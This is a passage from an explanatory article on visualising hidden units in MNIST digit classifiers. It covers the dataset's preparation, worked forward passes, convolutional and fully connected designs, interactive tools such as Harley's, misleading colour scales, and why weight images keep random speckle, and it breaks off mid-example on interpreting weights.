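# Visualising hidden units in MNIST digit classifiers

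## Handwritten digits, small classifiers and their hidden layers

An MNIST digit classifier is a program that takes a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit and identifies which digit, 0 to 9, it shows. MNIST is the collection of images used to train and test such programs. Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through several stages of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the network's outputs match the labels on thousands of examples. The stages between the image and the final output are the hidden layers, and each calculation in them is a hidden unit. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) explain in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that "hidden" means only that the outputs of these layers do not appear outside the network.

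Visualising hidden units means turning their outputs, and the numbers used to compute them, into pictures. Teachers do this to show how a network works, and researchers do it to find out why a network gives the answers it does. Digit networks suit the purpose because they are small. One standard design has 400 hidden units, few enough for a person to look at every one. The pictures are easy to make, but it is much harder to say how far they explain the network's decisions.

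### The MNIST images

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled MNIST in 1994 from two sets of handwritten digits that belonged to NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees had written one set and high-school students the other. NIST had intended the employees' digits for training and the students' much messier digits for testing. *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's web page, explains that the two sets were mixed so that results would not depend on which was used for training and which for testing, and that no writer appears in both the training and the test images.

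The training set has 60,000 images and the test set 10,000. The separation matters because, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a network could memorise its training examples and then do badly on new images. Researchers often hold back some training images as well, to choose between designs without using the test set. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, uses 54,000 images for training and 6,000 for such checks.

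Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels. Each pixel holds a number from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink), which most programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. Screens usually show the ink as white on black. The makers of MNIST scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. The originals were pure black and white, and the scaling smoothed them, which produced the grey levels. The makers then shifted each digit so that the centre of mass of its ink fell in the middle of the grid.

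This preparation makes the network's task much easier, because a given pixel sits at roughly the same place relative to the digit in every image and the border pixels are almost always dark. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost procedure in *Cold Case* and found a rounding error that puts the average digit half a pixel away from the true centre. Networks that they trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test images. They also traced the first 5,001 test images to the students and the other 4,999 to employees, whereas the dataset's web page gives the opposite order. Anyone who inspects a network on the first few hundred test images is therefore probably looking at the messier handwriting.

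### From pixels to an answer

A unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias, which makes a high output easier or harder to reach. A simple function then acts on the total. The usual choice today is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one alone. The result is the unit's activation for that input:

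activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The last layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, one score for each possible answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the highest logit gets the highest probability and is the network's answer.

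A network with four input pixels, two hidden units and two classes, "vertical" and "horizontal", is small enough to work through by hand. A 2 by 2 image with a bright left column has the pixel values (1, 0, 1, 0), read row by row. Hidden unit A has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), hidden unit B has the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), and both biases are zero.

A = ReLU(1×1 − 1×0 + 1×1 − 1×0) = ReLU(2) = 2

B = ReLU(1×1 + 1×0 − 1×1 − 1×0) = ReLU(0) = 0

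The logit for "vertical" is A − B = 2, and the logit for "horizontal" is B − A = −2. Softmax exponentiates the logits, giving e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The probability of "vertical" is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.14), or about 98%. This calculation, from pixels to probabilities, is a forward pass.

The same network fails on an image with a bright right column, (0, 1, 0, 1). Unit A's total is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and unit B gives 0 again. Both logits are therefore 0, and the network assigns the two classes equal probability. It recognises a vertical line only in the left column, even though its output is labelled "vertical".

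Convolution avoids this problem. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, a filter, across the image and calculates an activation at every position, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Suppose unit A's four weights serve as a filter on a 3 by 3 image with a bright middle column. The filter fits in four positions. In the two left-hand positions, the bright column lies under the negative weights, and the activation is 0. In the two right-hand positions, it lies under the positive weights, and the activation is 2. The feature map therefore has a column of zeros followed by a column of twos. If the bright column moves to the left edge of the image, the twos move to the left of the map. LeCun and colleagues describe the general property that shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

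Pooling then discards some information about position. Max pooling divides the feature map into small blocks, usually 2 by 2, and keeps only the highest activation in each. In the example, it reduces the map to a single 2, whether the bright column was in the middle or on the left. A bright column at the right edge still gives 0, because there is no dark column to its right. Adding a border of dark pixels around the image would fix this.

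### Two example networks

Two designs recur in work on digit networks. Both go back to the comparison of classifiers that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. In *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Harley (2015) trained networks of both designs for an online tool in which visitors draw a digit and watch the activations change.

One is a fully connected network, which means every unit takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. Its layers have 784, 300, 100 and 10 units. The 784 units are the pixels. Each of the 300 units in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one per pixel, and the whole network has 266,610 weights and biases.

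The other is a convolutional network. It places the digit on a 32 by 32 grid with a dark border and passes it through these stages:

| Stage | Result | Numbers in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Image with border | 32×32 pixels | 1,024 |
| 6 filters of 5×5 | 6 feature maps of 28×28 | 4,704 |
| Max pooling, 2×2 | 6 maps of 14×14 | 1,176 |
| 16 filters of 5×5 | 16 feature maps of 10×10 | 1,600 |
| Max pooling, 2×2 | 16 maps of 5×5 | 400 |
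| Fully connected layer | 120 activations | 120 |
| Fully connected layer | 100 activations | 100 |
| Output layer | 10 logits | 10 |

A filter in the second convolutional layer slides over several of the pooled maps at once and sums the results, so its activations can depend on combinations of the earlier patterns. The first convolutional layer produces thousands of activations but has only 156 weights and biases, 26 for each filter. The first hidden layer of the fully connected network has 235,500 weights and biases.

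The convolutional design closely resembles LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues built to read digits and which went into commercial bank-cheque readers. LeNet-5 had 84 units in its last hidden layer instead of 100, pooled by averaging where newer networks take the maximum, and used an S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU.

Both designs are accurate. In the 1998 tests, a classifier with no hidden layer got 88% of the test digits right, the fully connected network with 300 and 100 hidden units got 96.95%, and LeNet-5 got 99.05%. Harley reports about 96% and 99% for his two versions, which he trained on shifted, rotated and skewed digits as well as the originals. More recently, a LeNet with ReLU reached 98.99% in *Compound and Parallel Modes of Tropical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), and a network with a single hidden layer of only 20 units reached 93.9% in *Internal noise in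 deep neural networks* (2026). Larger modern networks reach up to 99.75%, according to 3Blue1Brown, a maker of animated mathematics lessons.

These figures slightly overstate the networks' accuracy, because researchers have been choosing designs by their scores on the same 10,000 test images for decades. MNIST originally had 60,000 test images, but 50,000 were never distributed. When Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing images, their LeNet-5's error rose from 0.82% on the standard test set to 1.08% on the recovered digits, and the error of a network with 800 hidden units rose from 1.61% to 2.02%. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

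### The strokes-to-digits hypothesis

A network's accuracy doesn't show how it arrives at its answers. People commonly expect early layers to find strokes and later layers to assemble them into digits. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* describes how this would work in a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. A unit in the first hidden layer would respond to a short edge in one place. A unit in the second would combine several edges to respond to a larger shape, such as a loop near the top of the image. An output unit would then need only the right combination of parts, such as a loop above a line for a 9. The lesson calls this a hope and leaves open whether a trained network works that way. Other teaching material is less careful. For example, Imperial College London's demonstration page *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)* lists as a key concept that early layers detect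 simple features and deeper layers combine them.

There are good reasons to expect the filters in a convolutional network to detect small parts of a digit. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be correlated, and a 5 by 5 filter can respond only to the pixels inside its window. LeCun and colleagues expected such filters to pick out edges, corners and the ends of strokes, which later layers would combine. In their example, the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke near the bottom are enough to identify a seven.

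The case is weaker for the fully connected network. The same paper notes that such a network ignores the layout of the image, so the pixels can be fed in any fixed order without affecting the outcome of training. If all 70,000 images were scrambled by the same rule, the network should do just as well, even though no person could make out a stroke in them. The design therefore doesn't favour strokes, and any that appear in the first hidden layer come from the images and from whatever helps to tell the digits apart.

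The word "find" is also a problem. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) warn in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that networks have no built-in ability to detect features that people name in advance. Training makes units respond to patterns in the data, and people later see some of those patterns as features. A unit that seems to respond to loops may be responding to something that accompanies loops in MNIST, such as a dark patch inside a ring of ink.

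The expectation is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If it is right, the weights of many units in the first hidden layer should form short edges. A unit that detects upper loops should activate strongly on 8s and 9s by many different writers and weakly on 1s. Setting that unit's activation to zero should reduce the network's accuracy on 8s and 9s more than on 1s.

### Three questions about a hidden unit

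What a unit does on one image, what it detects, and whether the network relies on it are separate questions, and the four-pixel network shows why. People often treat evidence about what a unit does on one image as evidence about what it detects, or evidence about what it detects as evidence that the network relies on it.

Unit A's activation on the image with the bright left column is exactly 2, but this value describes the unit's response to that image only.

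Unit A is simple enough that its weights show what it responds to in general. It subtracts the brightness of the right column from that of the left and outputs the difference if it is positive. No image with pixels between 0 and 1 activates it more than the bright left column does. But a single bright pixel in the top left corner gives it an activation of 1, so it would be an overstatement to say that A detects vertical lines. Deep inside a digit network, the weights apply to other units' activations rather than to pixels, so finding out what a unit responds to usually requires trying many images.

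A hidden unit's effect on the answer depends on both its activation and its outgoing weights. On the image of a bright left column, unit A adds 2 to the logit for "vertical" and subtracts 2 from the logit for "horizontal". Setting A's activation to 0 lowers the probability of "vertical" from 98% to 50%. Unit B has outgoing weights of the same size, but it adds nothing to either logit on this image because its activation is zero. If both of A's outgoing weights were changed to zero, A would no longer affect the answer. It would still have an activation of 2 on this image and respond to bright left columns in general, so a picture of the hidden activations would look the same as before.

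*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) treats the last two questions separately for a digit classifier. To see what a hidden unit responds to, it averages all the training images that activate the unit and compares the result with the average of the remaining images. To see how the unit affects the answer, it examines the weights between the hidden layer and the output. These weights indicate that the classifier does not rely on any single hidden unit, so a unit can have a clear, digit-like average image and still have little effect on the output.

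## Hidden activations on a digit the user draws

The easiest way to see what hidden units do on one image is to draw a digit and watch their activations. Several websites connect a drawing pad to a trained network. As the user draws, the site runs a forward pass and colours each unit by its activation. Users can try shapes that MNIST doesn't contain, such as a 7 without its bar or a figure halfway between a 1 and a 2. AI4K12, an initiative for teaching AI in schools, lists several such demonstrations.

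### From the drawing pad to the answer

The pad usually has more pixels than the network's input, so the program first shrinks (downsamples) the drawing. Suppose the pad is 280 by 280 pixels and the program averages each 10 by 10 block into one input pixel. A vertical line 10 pad pixels wide that exactly covers one column of blocks becomes one column of input pixels with the value 1. If the user draws the same line five pad pixels further right, it half covers two columns of blocks and becomes two columns of input pixels with the value 0.5. The lines differ only in position on the pad, but the network receives different pixel values. Some programs also resize the digit and centre it in the grid before the forward pass.

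What happens next depends on the network. In the convolutional network that Harley trained for his online tool, the drawing passes through these stages:

| Stage | What the display shows | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32×32 pixels | The drawing has ink at this pixel |
| First convolution | 6 feature maps | The filter matched the 5×5 patch of pixels here |
| First pooling | 6 smaller maps | The filter matched in at least one of four neighbouring positions |
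| Second convolution | 16 feature maps | The filter matched a combination of earlier activations, drawn from a 14×14 patch of pixels |
| Second pooling | 16 maps of 5×5 | Such a match occurred somewhere in a 16×16 patch |
| Fully connected layers | 120 units, then 100 | The unit's weighted sum over the whole previous layer was high |
| Output | 10 units | This digit has a high score |

The later maps are less precise because each unit covers a larger patch of the image. In the second convolutional layer, the patch is 14 by 14 pixels, about half the area of the 20 by 20 box that holds an MNIST digit, so a bright spot can show activity near the upper part of a digit but not at the end of a particular stroke. In the fully connected layers, a unit's position on the screen has no meaning and depends only on how the program numbered the units. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) point out in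 *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that the order of the units in such a layer is irrelevant.

Tools use different colours for activations. Harley's palette gets steadily brighter from low to high values, and he uses it for both activations and weights. On Imperial College London's demonstration page, brighter means a stronger activation. *MNIST Neural Network Visualizer*, a browser tool online in 2026, shows low and negative activations in blue and high ones in coral. CNN Explainer, a teaching tool for convolutional networks, uses white for zero and shades towards red or blue for values further from it. A dark blue square can mean a weak response in one tool and a large value in another, so it helps to check the legend first.

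### Harley's tool

Harley published his tool in 2015 for students who were learning to design and train networks. Most interactive demonstrations at the time used toy networks, and diagrams of realistic networks often drew each layer as a solid block. He wanted to show every unit of a network that could recognise digits.

Harley's main obstacle was the number of connections. In his fully connected network, 235,200 weights link the pixels to the first hidden layer, and a diagram with a line for each would be solid colour. His tool therefore draws lines only when the user points at a unit, and only those that lead into it. That means 784 lines for a unit in the first hidden layer of the fully connected network, and 25 for a unit in the first convolutional layer, one for each pixel under the filter.

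Clicking on a unit shows its calculation, including its inputs and the resulting activation. For a convolutional unit, the tool also shows the filter and the part of the image beneath it. This is the most useful part of the design for understanding a bright unit, because the colour alone doesn't show which inputs and weights produced the activation.

Visitors can choose the convolutional network (about 99% accurate) or the fully connected one (about 96%). Each has a three-dimensional version and a flat version, which makes it easier to see all the units at once. Training on shifted, rotated and skewed digits made the fully connected network slightly better at recognising such drawings, although its accuracy was about a percentage point below the earlier result for the same design. Both networks still do best with upright, centred drawings, according to Harley's project page.

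An early version had a "Go" button that sent the finished drawing to the network. Test users didn't know what to do with it and wondered why nothing happened when they drew, so Harley removed it and ran the network after every stroke. As a result, the network also classifies unfinished digits. *Open Source Dataset and Deep Learning Models for Online Digit Gesture Recognition* (2017), a study of digits drawn on touchscreens, includes examples that its network misclassified because later strokes were missing. A wrong prediction for a half-drawn 4 therefore doesn't mean that the network has trouble with finished 4s.

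Harley most strongly recommends gradually turning a 1 into a 2. As the drawing changes, the output unit for 1 becomes less active and the output unit for 2 becomes more active. The pad has an eraser, so the user can undo a change and check that the previous classification returns.

This experiment is better than drawing a fresh 1 and a fresh 2, which would differ in many ways at once. It can show which added stroke changed the answer, but not which hidden units were responsible, because a single stroke changes many activations and some of the units may respond only to the extra ink. A sensible control is to erase the new stroke and draw one of equal length elsewhere. If a hidden unit brightens just as much for the second stroke, it probably doesn't respond specifically to the foot of a 2.

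The exercise is harder to interpret in a tool that centres the drawing automatically. Suppose a 1 consists of 20 pixels of ink in column 14, and the user adds a foot of 10 pixels in columns 15 to 24. The ink's average column moves from 14 to about 15.8. A program that centres by the average position of the ink would shift the whole digit about two pixels left, so activations would change even around the part the user left alone.

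Harley's evaluation measured only how quickly the tool responds. On a desktop computer, it processed a change to the drawing in 36 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough to feel continuous to a user, which requires a response within a tenth of a second. On an iPad 2, it took about 250 milliseconds, which still feels immediate. Harley wrote that the tool's educational value would ideally be tested in a randomised trial with machine-learning students, which he left to future work. His evaluation therefore supports the claim that the tool is pleasant to experiment with, but does not show whether using it helps people understand networks better.

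### Other viewers and their evaluations

Karpathy's *ConvNetJS MNIST demo*, which appeared before Harley's tool, trains a convolutional network in the visitor's browser and shows each layer's activations on example digits during training. Karpathy says the network should reach about 99% accuracy within a few minutes. It uses random 24 by 24 crops of the images and averages the probabilities from four crops for each prediction, so one set of feature maps can't fully account for the result. Harley's main criticisms were that visitors could not draw their own digits and that the page listed the layers in order without showing how they connect.

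Yosinski and colleagues built a live viewer for a much larger network, trained on photographs in 1,000 categories. The user points a webcam at objects and watches the activations change. The viewer shows one layer as a grid of 256 grey maps, each 13 by 13, in arbitrary order. By moving around in front of the camera, the researchers found a map that responded to faces across changes in size, pose and lighting, even though "face" was not one of the categories. Live input helps with this kind of discovery because the user can vary one condition after another and see the result at once. A user can do the same with digits by moving a loop around the pad or making it smaller to see whether a map still responds.

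*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) focuses on connecting an overview of the network to the arithmetic inside it. It runs a small convolutional network that sorts colour photographs into ten everyday classes. Users start with a view of all the feature maps, click on one to see an animation of the filter sliding over its inputs, and click again to see the multiplication and addition at one position.

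Wang and colleagues watched 16 students use the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes and then asked them to rate it. Average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. The researchers' observations are more informative. Many students were drawn to the animation of the sliding filter, but they reported understanding convolution only after reading the explanatory text or opening the view with the formula. Several could follow a layer's calculation but still asked why the network needed it. The study had no comparison group, and all 16 students had volunteered because they wanted to learn about these networks. The researchers themselves called for quantitative studies of learning.

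A newer comparison also did not test what participants learned; its questions covered usability, effort and trust. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) had 31 graduate students who had already studied neural networks try seven visualisation tools for about five to seven minutes each. On a standard usability questionnaire, where a score above 68 out of 100 is better than average, CNN Explainer scored 65.48 and NeuroViz, the researchers' own tool for watching a network train, scored 80.97. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. Sharma and Rawassizadeh plan to study learning outcomes later.

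The browser tools of 2025 and 2026 largely follow Harley's plan. *MNIST Digit Classification* shows a fully connected network in three dimensions beside a chart of the ten probabilities. *MNIST Neural Network Visualizer* does much the same for a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. To avoid clutter, it draws only the strongest weights into each unit, 24 at the setting shown on the page. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, so it leaves out 97% of them. The strongest weights may also come from blank pixels, and these add nothing to the unit's activation for that drawing.

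Imperial College London's page also lets the user watch the feature maps change during training. Its network has four filters in the first convolutional layer and eight in the second. The user can start with random weights and advance one epoch (one pass through the training images) at a time.

### Why networks misread drawings

Networks that classify 98% or 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly often do worse on digits drawn with a mouse or a finger. CodeCraft, a programming tutorial site, attributes this to the difference between MNIST's uniform pen-written digits and what people draw with a mouse or trackpad. In the touchscreen study, a network trained and tested on touchscreen digits reached 98.5%, close to the usual results on MNIST, so the drop comes from training on one kind of digit and testing on another, not from the drawing surface.

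Stroke width can be one such difference. Imperial College London tells visitors to its page to use bold strokes because the network may not detect thin ones. If a thin line covers half of each input pixel along its path, those pixels have the value 0.5 instead of 1, so the line contributes half as much to a first-layer unit's weighted sum. If the unit's bias is negative, adding it may bring the total below zero, in which case ReLU outputs zero.

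Size and position matter too. A program that prepares drawings for a network trained on MNIST should repeat the scaling and centring that LeCun and colleagues applied to the original digits:

1. Make the background 0 and the ink 1. Many drawing programs store white as the highest value, so a black drawing on a white pad needs inverting.
2. Crop the drawing to the smallest rectangle that contains all the ink.
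3. Shrink or enlarge it, without changing its proportions, until the longer side measures 20 pixels, and keep the grey levels that appear along the edges.
4. Place it on a 28 by 28 grid so that the centre of mass of the ink is in the middle.

A common mistake is to stretch the cropped digit until it fills the grid. The digit is then 40% taller than it would be in MNIST, and its top and bottom strokes fall on pixels that are almost always dark in the training images. A fully connected network has had little chance to learn useful weights for those pixels.

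Resizing also changes the width of the strokes. If the user draws a digit 200 pixels tall on a 280 by 280 pad with a pen 20 pixels wide, shrinking the digit to 20 pixels tall makes its strokes 2 pixels wide. A digit drawn half as tall with the same pen ends up with strokes 4 pixels wide. A program can therefore get the size and position right and still give the network an unusually thin or thick digit.

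People also adapt to the network. *Handwritten Character Recognition from Wearable Passive RFID* (2020) describes a test of a wearable device on which people drew digits and immediately saw the network's classifications. The network classified 94.6% of the digits correctly, far more than it had on previously recorded drawings. The researchers believed that users had learned from the screen to write in a way the network could recognise. If so, someone who practises on a drawing pad for ten minutes will overestimate the network's accuracy.

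A fairer test is to collect drawings from people who can't see the answers and then count the errors. UC San Diego's *MNIST Digit Recognizer* makes collecting easier because it lets users download their drawings, with labels if they wish, for testing other networks. It runs a small network that scores 98.5% on the MNIST test set.

### Why a scribble still gets a digit

A digit network has ten outputs, and none of them means "not a digit". The ten softmax probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one digit must get 10% or more. The program reports the digit with the highest probability, whatever the user drew. Even an empty pad produces an answer, because when every pixel is zero, the first layer's weighted sums equal the biases and the rest of the forward pass proceeds as usual.

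The probability for a scribble can also be high. Suppose the logit for 3 is 5 and the other nine logits are 0. The probability of 3 is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9e⁰) ≈ 148.4 / 157.4 ≈ 94%

If the logit for 3 is 0 and the other nine are −5, the probability is again 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A high probability means that 3 scored well above the other digits, but the drawing may not look much like a 3.

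Yosinski and colleagues saw a related effect in their webcam viewer. When none of the network's categories was in view, the probabilities stayed low, as they expected, but fluctuated a great deal, often only because of camera noise. The last hidden layers also fluctuated, while the earlier layers were steadier. When a user draws a scribble, a large change in the late hidden units may therefore reflect a tiny change in the drawing.

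The activations for a user's drawing show what the network calculated on its way to an answer, but they don't by themselves show which part of the drawing led to that answer. One student who tried CNN Explainer uploaded a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers, saw a high score for "ladybug" and suggested that a red dot was the cause. The guess is reasonable, and painting over the dot would test it.

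### What a feature map shows

A bright spot in a feature map shows where on the drawing the filter's weighted sum was high. If a first-layer map is bright along the left side of an 8 and dark elsewhere, the filter matched the patches on the left side of that drawing and did not match the others.

The map does not show what else would have matched. Harley describes an activation as a measure of how closely the input matches the unit's "ideal input", but different patches can produce the same activation. Unit A's filter from the four-pixel network, with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and a bias of zero, gives an activation of 1 for a single bright pixel in the top left corner. It gives exactly the same activation for each of these patches:

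- a faint vertical line, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0): 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- a bright corner, (1, 1, 1, 0): 1 − 1 + 1 = 1

A user who saw the filter respond only to vertical lines might call it a vertical-line detector and never discover the corner. The problem is worse in deeper layers, where the possible inputs are more varied. Yosinski and colleagues describe a map that responded most strongly to dogs' faces. In a live scene, it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The nine training images that activated it most contained no flowers, so someone who looked only at those images would have missed this response.

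The user can test a feature map's label by drawing shapes that might prove it wrong. If a map seems to detect loops, the user can draw a filled blob, a loop with a gap and two parallel lines. If the map responds to the blob as strongly as to a loop, the label "loop detector" is wrong or at least too narrow. A label that passes a handful of these tests could still be wrong, since there are always more shapes to try.

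Even an untrained first-layer filter can produce a recognisable outline of the digit, so a digit-shaped feature map does not show that the filter has learned anything. Wherever the drawing is blank, the filter receives only zeros and gives the same activation at every position, so its map can vary only near the ink. Imperial College London's page, however, describes the maps from random weights as noisy and meaningless. To find out what training has added, a user can compare the trained map with the map from random weights on the same drawing.

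The map also doesn't show whether the match affected the answer, because a bright unit has no effect if the later layers give it no weight.

### How colour scales mislead

Many programs that display activations as colours scale each map separately, giving its lowest activation the darkest colour and its highest the brightest. Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, does this by default. This scaling makes the pattern within each map easier to see but hides how strong the activations are.

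These three maps would all show the full range from black to white if the program scaled them separately:

| Map | Activations | Brightness with a scale per map | Brightness with one scale from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 8 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| B | 0 to 0.4 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| C | 2 to 2.4 | 0% to 100% | 25% to 30% |

Because each map is scaled separately, maps A and B look equally strong, even though B's strongest response is a twentieth of A's. Map C has nearly the same activation everywhere, perhaps because of a large bias, but the scaling turns this slight variation into a high-contrast pattern. Its black areas are also misleading, because the unit's activation there is 2, not 0.

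Rescaling the activation map separately for each drawing can also make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose a user erases the loop of a 9, and the highest activation in a map falls from 8 to 0.4. After rescaling, the brightest spot is still white and the map looks almost unchanged. The user might conclude that the filter does not respond to loops, even though its peak response has fallen by 95%.

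A common scale fixes both problems but can hide patterns in maps with low activations. If one map reaches 80 and the rest stay below 4, the rest will look almost black. CNN Explainer keeps a legend on the screen and lets the user change the range of the colour scale for different groups of layers. Printing the highest activation beside each map is simpler and works with either kind of scaling.

Even on a common scale, a brighter map isn't necessarily more important. Multiplying a ReLU filter's weights and bias by 10 makes every activation in its map 10 times as large. Dividing the next layer's weights for that map by 10 cancels this exactly, so the network gives the same answer to every drawing even though the map looks brighter. Comparing one map across two drawings avoids this problem because the filter is the same both times, provided that the program uses the same colour range for both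 pictures.

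## Weights shown as images

A weight image shows the 784 weights of a first-layer unit in a fully connected digit network, arranged on the same 28 by 28 grid as the pixels. Programs usually draw positive weights in one colour, negative weights in another and weights near zero in a neutral shade. Ink on a pixel with a positive weight raises the unit's weighted sum, and ink on a pixel with a negative weight lowers it. Unlike a display of activations, the weight image doesn't depend on a particular drawing, so it is evidence about what the unit responds to in general.

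### The weight image as a preferred input

Among images with the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), the weight image is also the unit's preferred input, meaning the one that gives the highest weighted sum. A limit like this is needed because doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum, which would otherwise have no maximum.

Let w be the list of weights, x the list of pixel values and w·x their weighted sum. Then

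w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the norms and θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with 784 dimensions. The unit fixes |w|, and the restriction fixes |x|, so only cos θ can vary. It reaches its highest value, 1, when x is a positive multiple of w. The bias adds the same amount for every image, and ReLU never turns a lower total into a higher activation, so no other image with that norm activates the unit more.

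This preferred input has negative pixels wherever the weights are negative, but no drawing has less than zero ink. The result therefore changes with the images that the comparison allows. For a unit with three pixels and the weights (3, 1, −2), the preferred inputs are:

| Images allowed | Preferred input |
|---|---|
| Norm 1, any pixel values | (0.80, 0.27, −0.53) |
| Norm 1, no negative pixels | (0.95, 0.32, 0) |
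| Any norm, pixels from 0 to 1 | (1, 1, 0) |

In the last row, the first two pixels are equally bright although one weight is three times the other. These images need not look like digits. For units in deeper layers there is usually no such formula, so people search for a preferred input by changing the pixels step by step, a method called activation maximisation.

### Strokes, blobs and noise

3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson in the same series as the video *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017), searches the series' network for the short edges predicted by the strokes-to-digits hypothesis. The network has 13,002 weights and biases and is about 96% accurate. Its weight images look almost random, with some loose blobs and no isolated edges.

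In the series' drawing demo, clicking on a first-layer unit opens its weight grid, and drawing on the pad reveals the weights under the ink. 3Blue1Brown suggests extending a 3 into an 8, watching which hidden units change as the prediction switches, and using the weight grids to work out why.

Other digit networks have much cleaner weights. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained networks with a different kind of hidden layer and extracted images from the weights. Depending on the training method, the images ranged from speckled patterns to smooth curves and whole digits. The network with the speckled images got 98.05% of held-out digits right, and the one with the cleanest images did equally well, so a messy weight image doesn't mean the classifier is bad.

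### Why blank pixels keep random weights

Much of the speckle dates from before training, which starts from small random weights. Let z be a unit's weighted sum plus its bias, and let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for one training image. The weight wᵢ affects the loss only through z, and raising wᵢ by a small amount raises z by that amount times the pixel value xᵢ. The gradient for this weight is therefore

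∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂z) × xᵢ

Each weight's gradient is the unit's error signal, which is the same for all 784 weights, multiplied by the value of that weight's pixel. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its gradient. *What is backpropagation really doing?* (Sanderson and Pullen, 2017) describes the same rule as adjusting weights in proportion to the activations they multiply.

If a pixel is zero in every training image, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. This happens at the edges and corners of MNIST images, which the digits leave blank. The weights there appear as speckle that contains no information about digits. They also have no effect on how the network classifies a normal digit, because it multiplies them by zero.

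Untrained weights on border pixels can affect the network's output when an image has bright pixels there. 3Blue1Brown shows that the network with 16 units per layer confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5, and attributes this to training that included only centred digits and rewarded complete confidence. The noise also lights up the border, so the untrained weights enter the sum and may contribute to the answer, although 3Blue1Brown doesn't test this.

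The gradient formula also explains the grain in the middle of a weight image. Each training step adds a multiple of one or more training images to the unit's weights. With the simplest form of gradient descent, this gives

final weights = starting weights + a weighted sum of training images

The weighted sum of digit images tends to look like soft blobs because many digits overlap in it. The random starting weights remain underneath as grain. Subtracting a saved copy of them from the final weights removes the grain and shows what training added. If a ReLU unit's total is negative for every training image, its error signal is always zero, so its entire weight image stays random.

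Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.5, the fraction is 0.0005. One pass through 60,000 images in batches of 100 takes 600 steps, which leaves a border weight at 0.9995⁶⁰⁰, or about 74%, of its starting value. After ten passes, about 5% remains, and the border looks almost uniform.

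Pixels that are lit in only a few training images cause a different kind of speckle. Their weights change only when one of those images comes up, so they can become fitted to a few untidy digits. In the networks that Pearce and colleagues trained without weight decay or added noise, the extracted images had large values near the edge, where pixels are rarely lit. The researchers suggest that the networks had overfitted to outliers. A border weight that has grown a great deal may come from such outliers, unlike one that has barely moved from its starting value.

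The border looks different if the background isn't zero. Many programs normalise MNIST by subtracting the average pixel value, about 0.13, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.31. A blank pixel then has the value −0.42, and the gradient for its weight is −0.42 times the error signal. The gradient for the bias is the error signal. With simple gradient descent and no weight decay, the weight of every always-blank pixel therefore changes by −0.42 times as much as the bias. The border keeps its random grain but gains a uniform tint, which reflects the change in the bias rather than ink. If the images are black on white, with a background of 1, these weights change by the same amount as the bias.

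Normalising each pixel by its own average and standard deviation brings back the original problem, because a pixel that never varies becomes zero. It also exaggerates pixels that are rarely lit. A pixel that is fully lit in 60 of the 60,000 training images has an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.032, so its normalised value when lit is about 32. In those 60 images, the gradient for its weight is about 32 times what it would be with the raw pixel value and the same error signal.

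### Weighted pixels and informative pixels

Even where training has clearly shaped a weight, the pixel may contain no information about what the unit detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this argument about brain recordings, because researchers were treating classifier weights as maps of brain activity. It applies equally to pixels. Suppose that s is the signal, d is a disturbance that varies independently of it, and

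- pixel 1 = s + d
- pixel 2 = d

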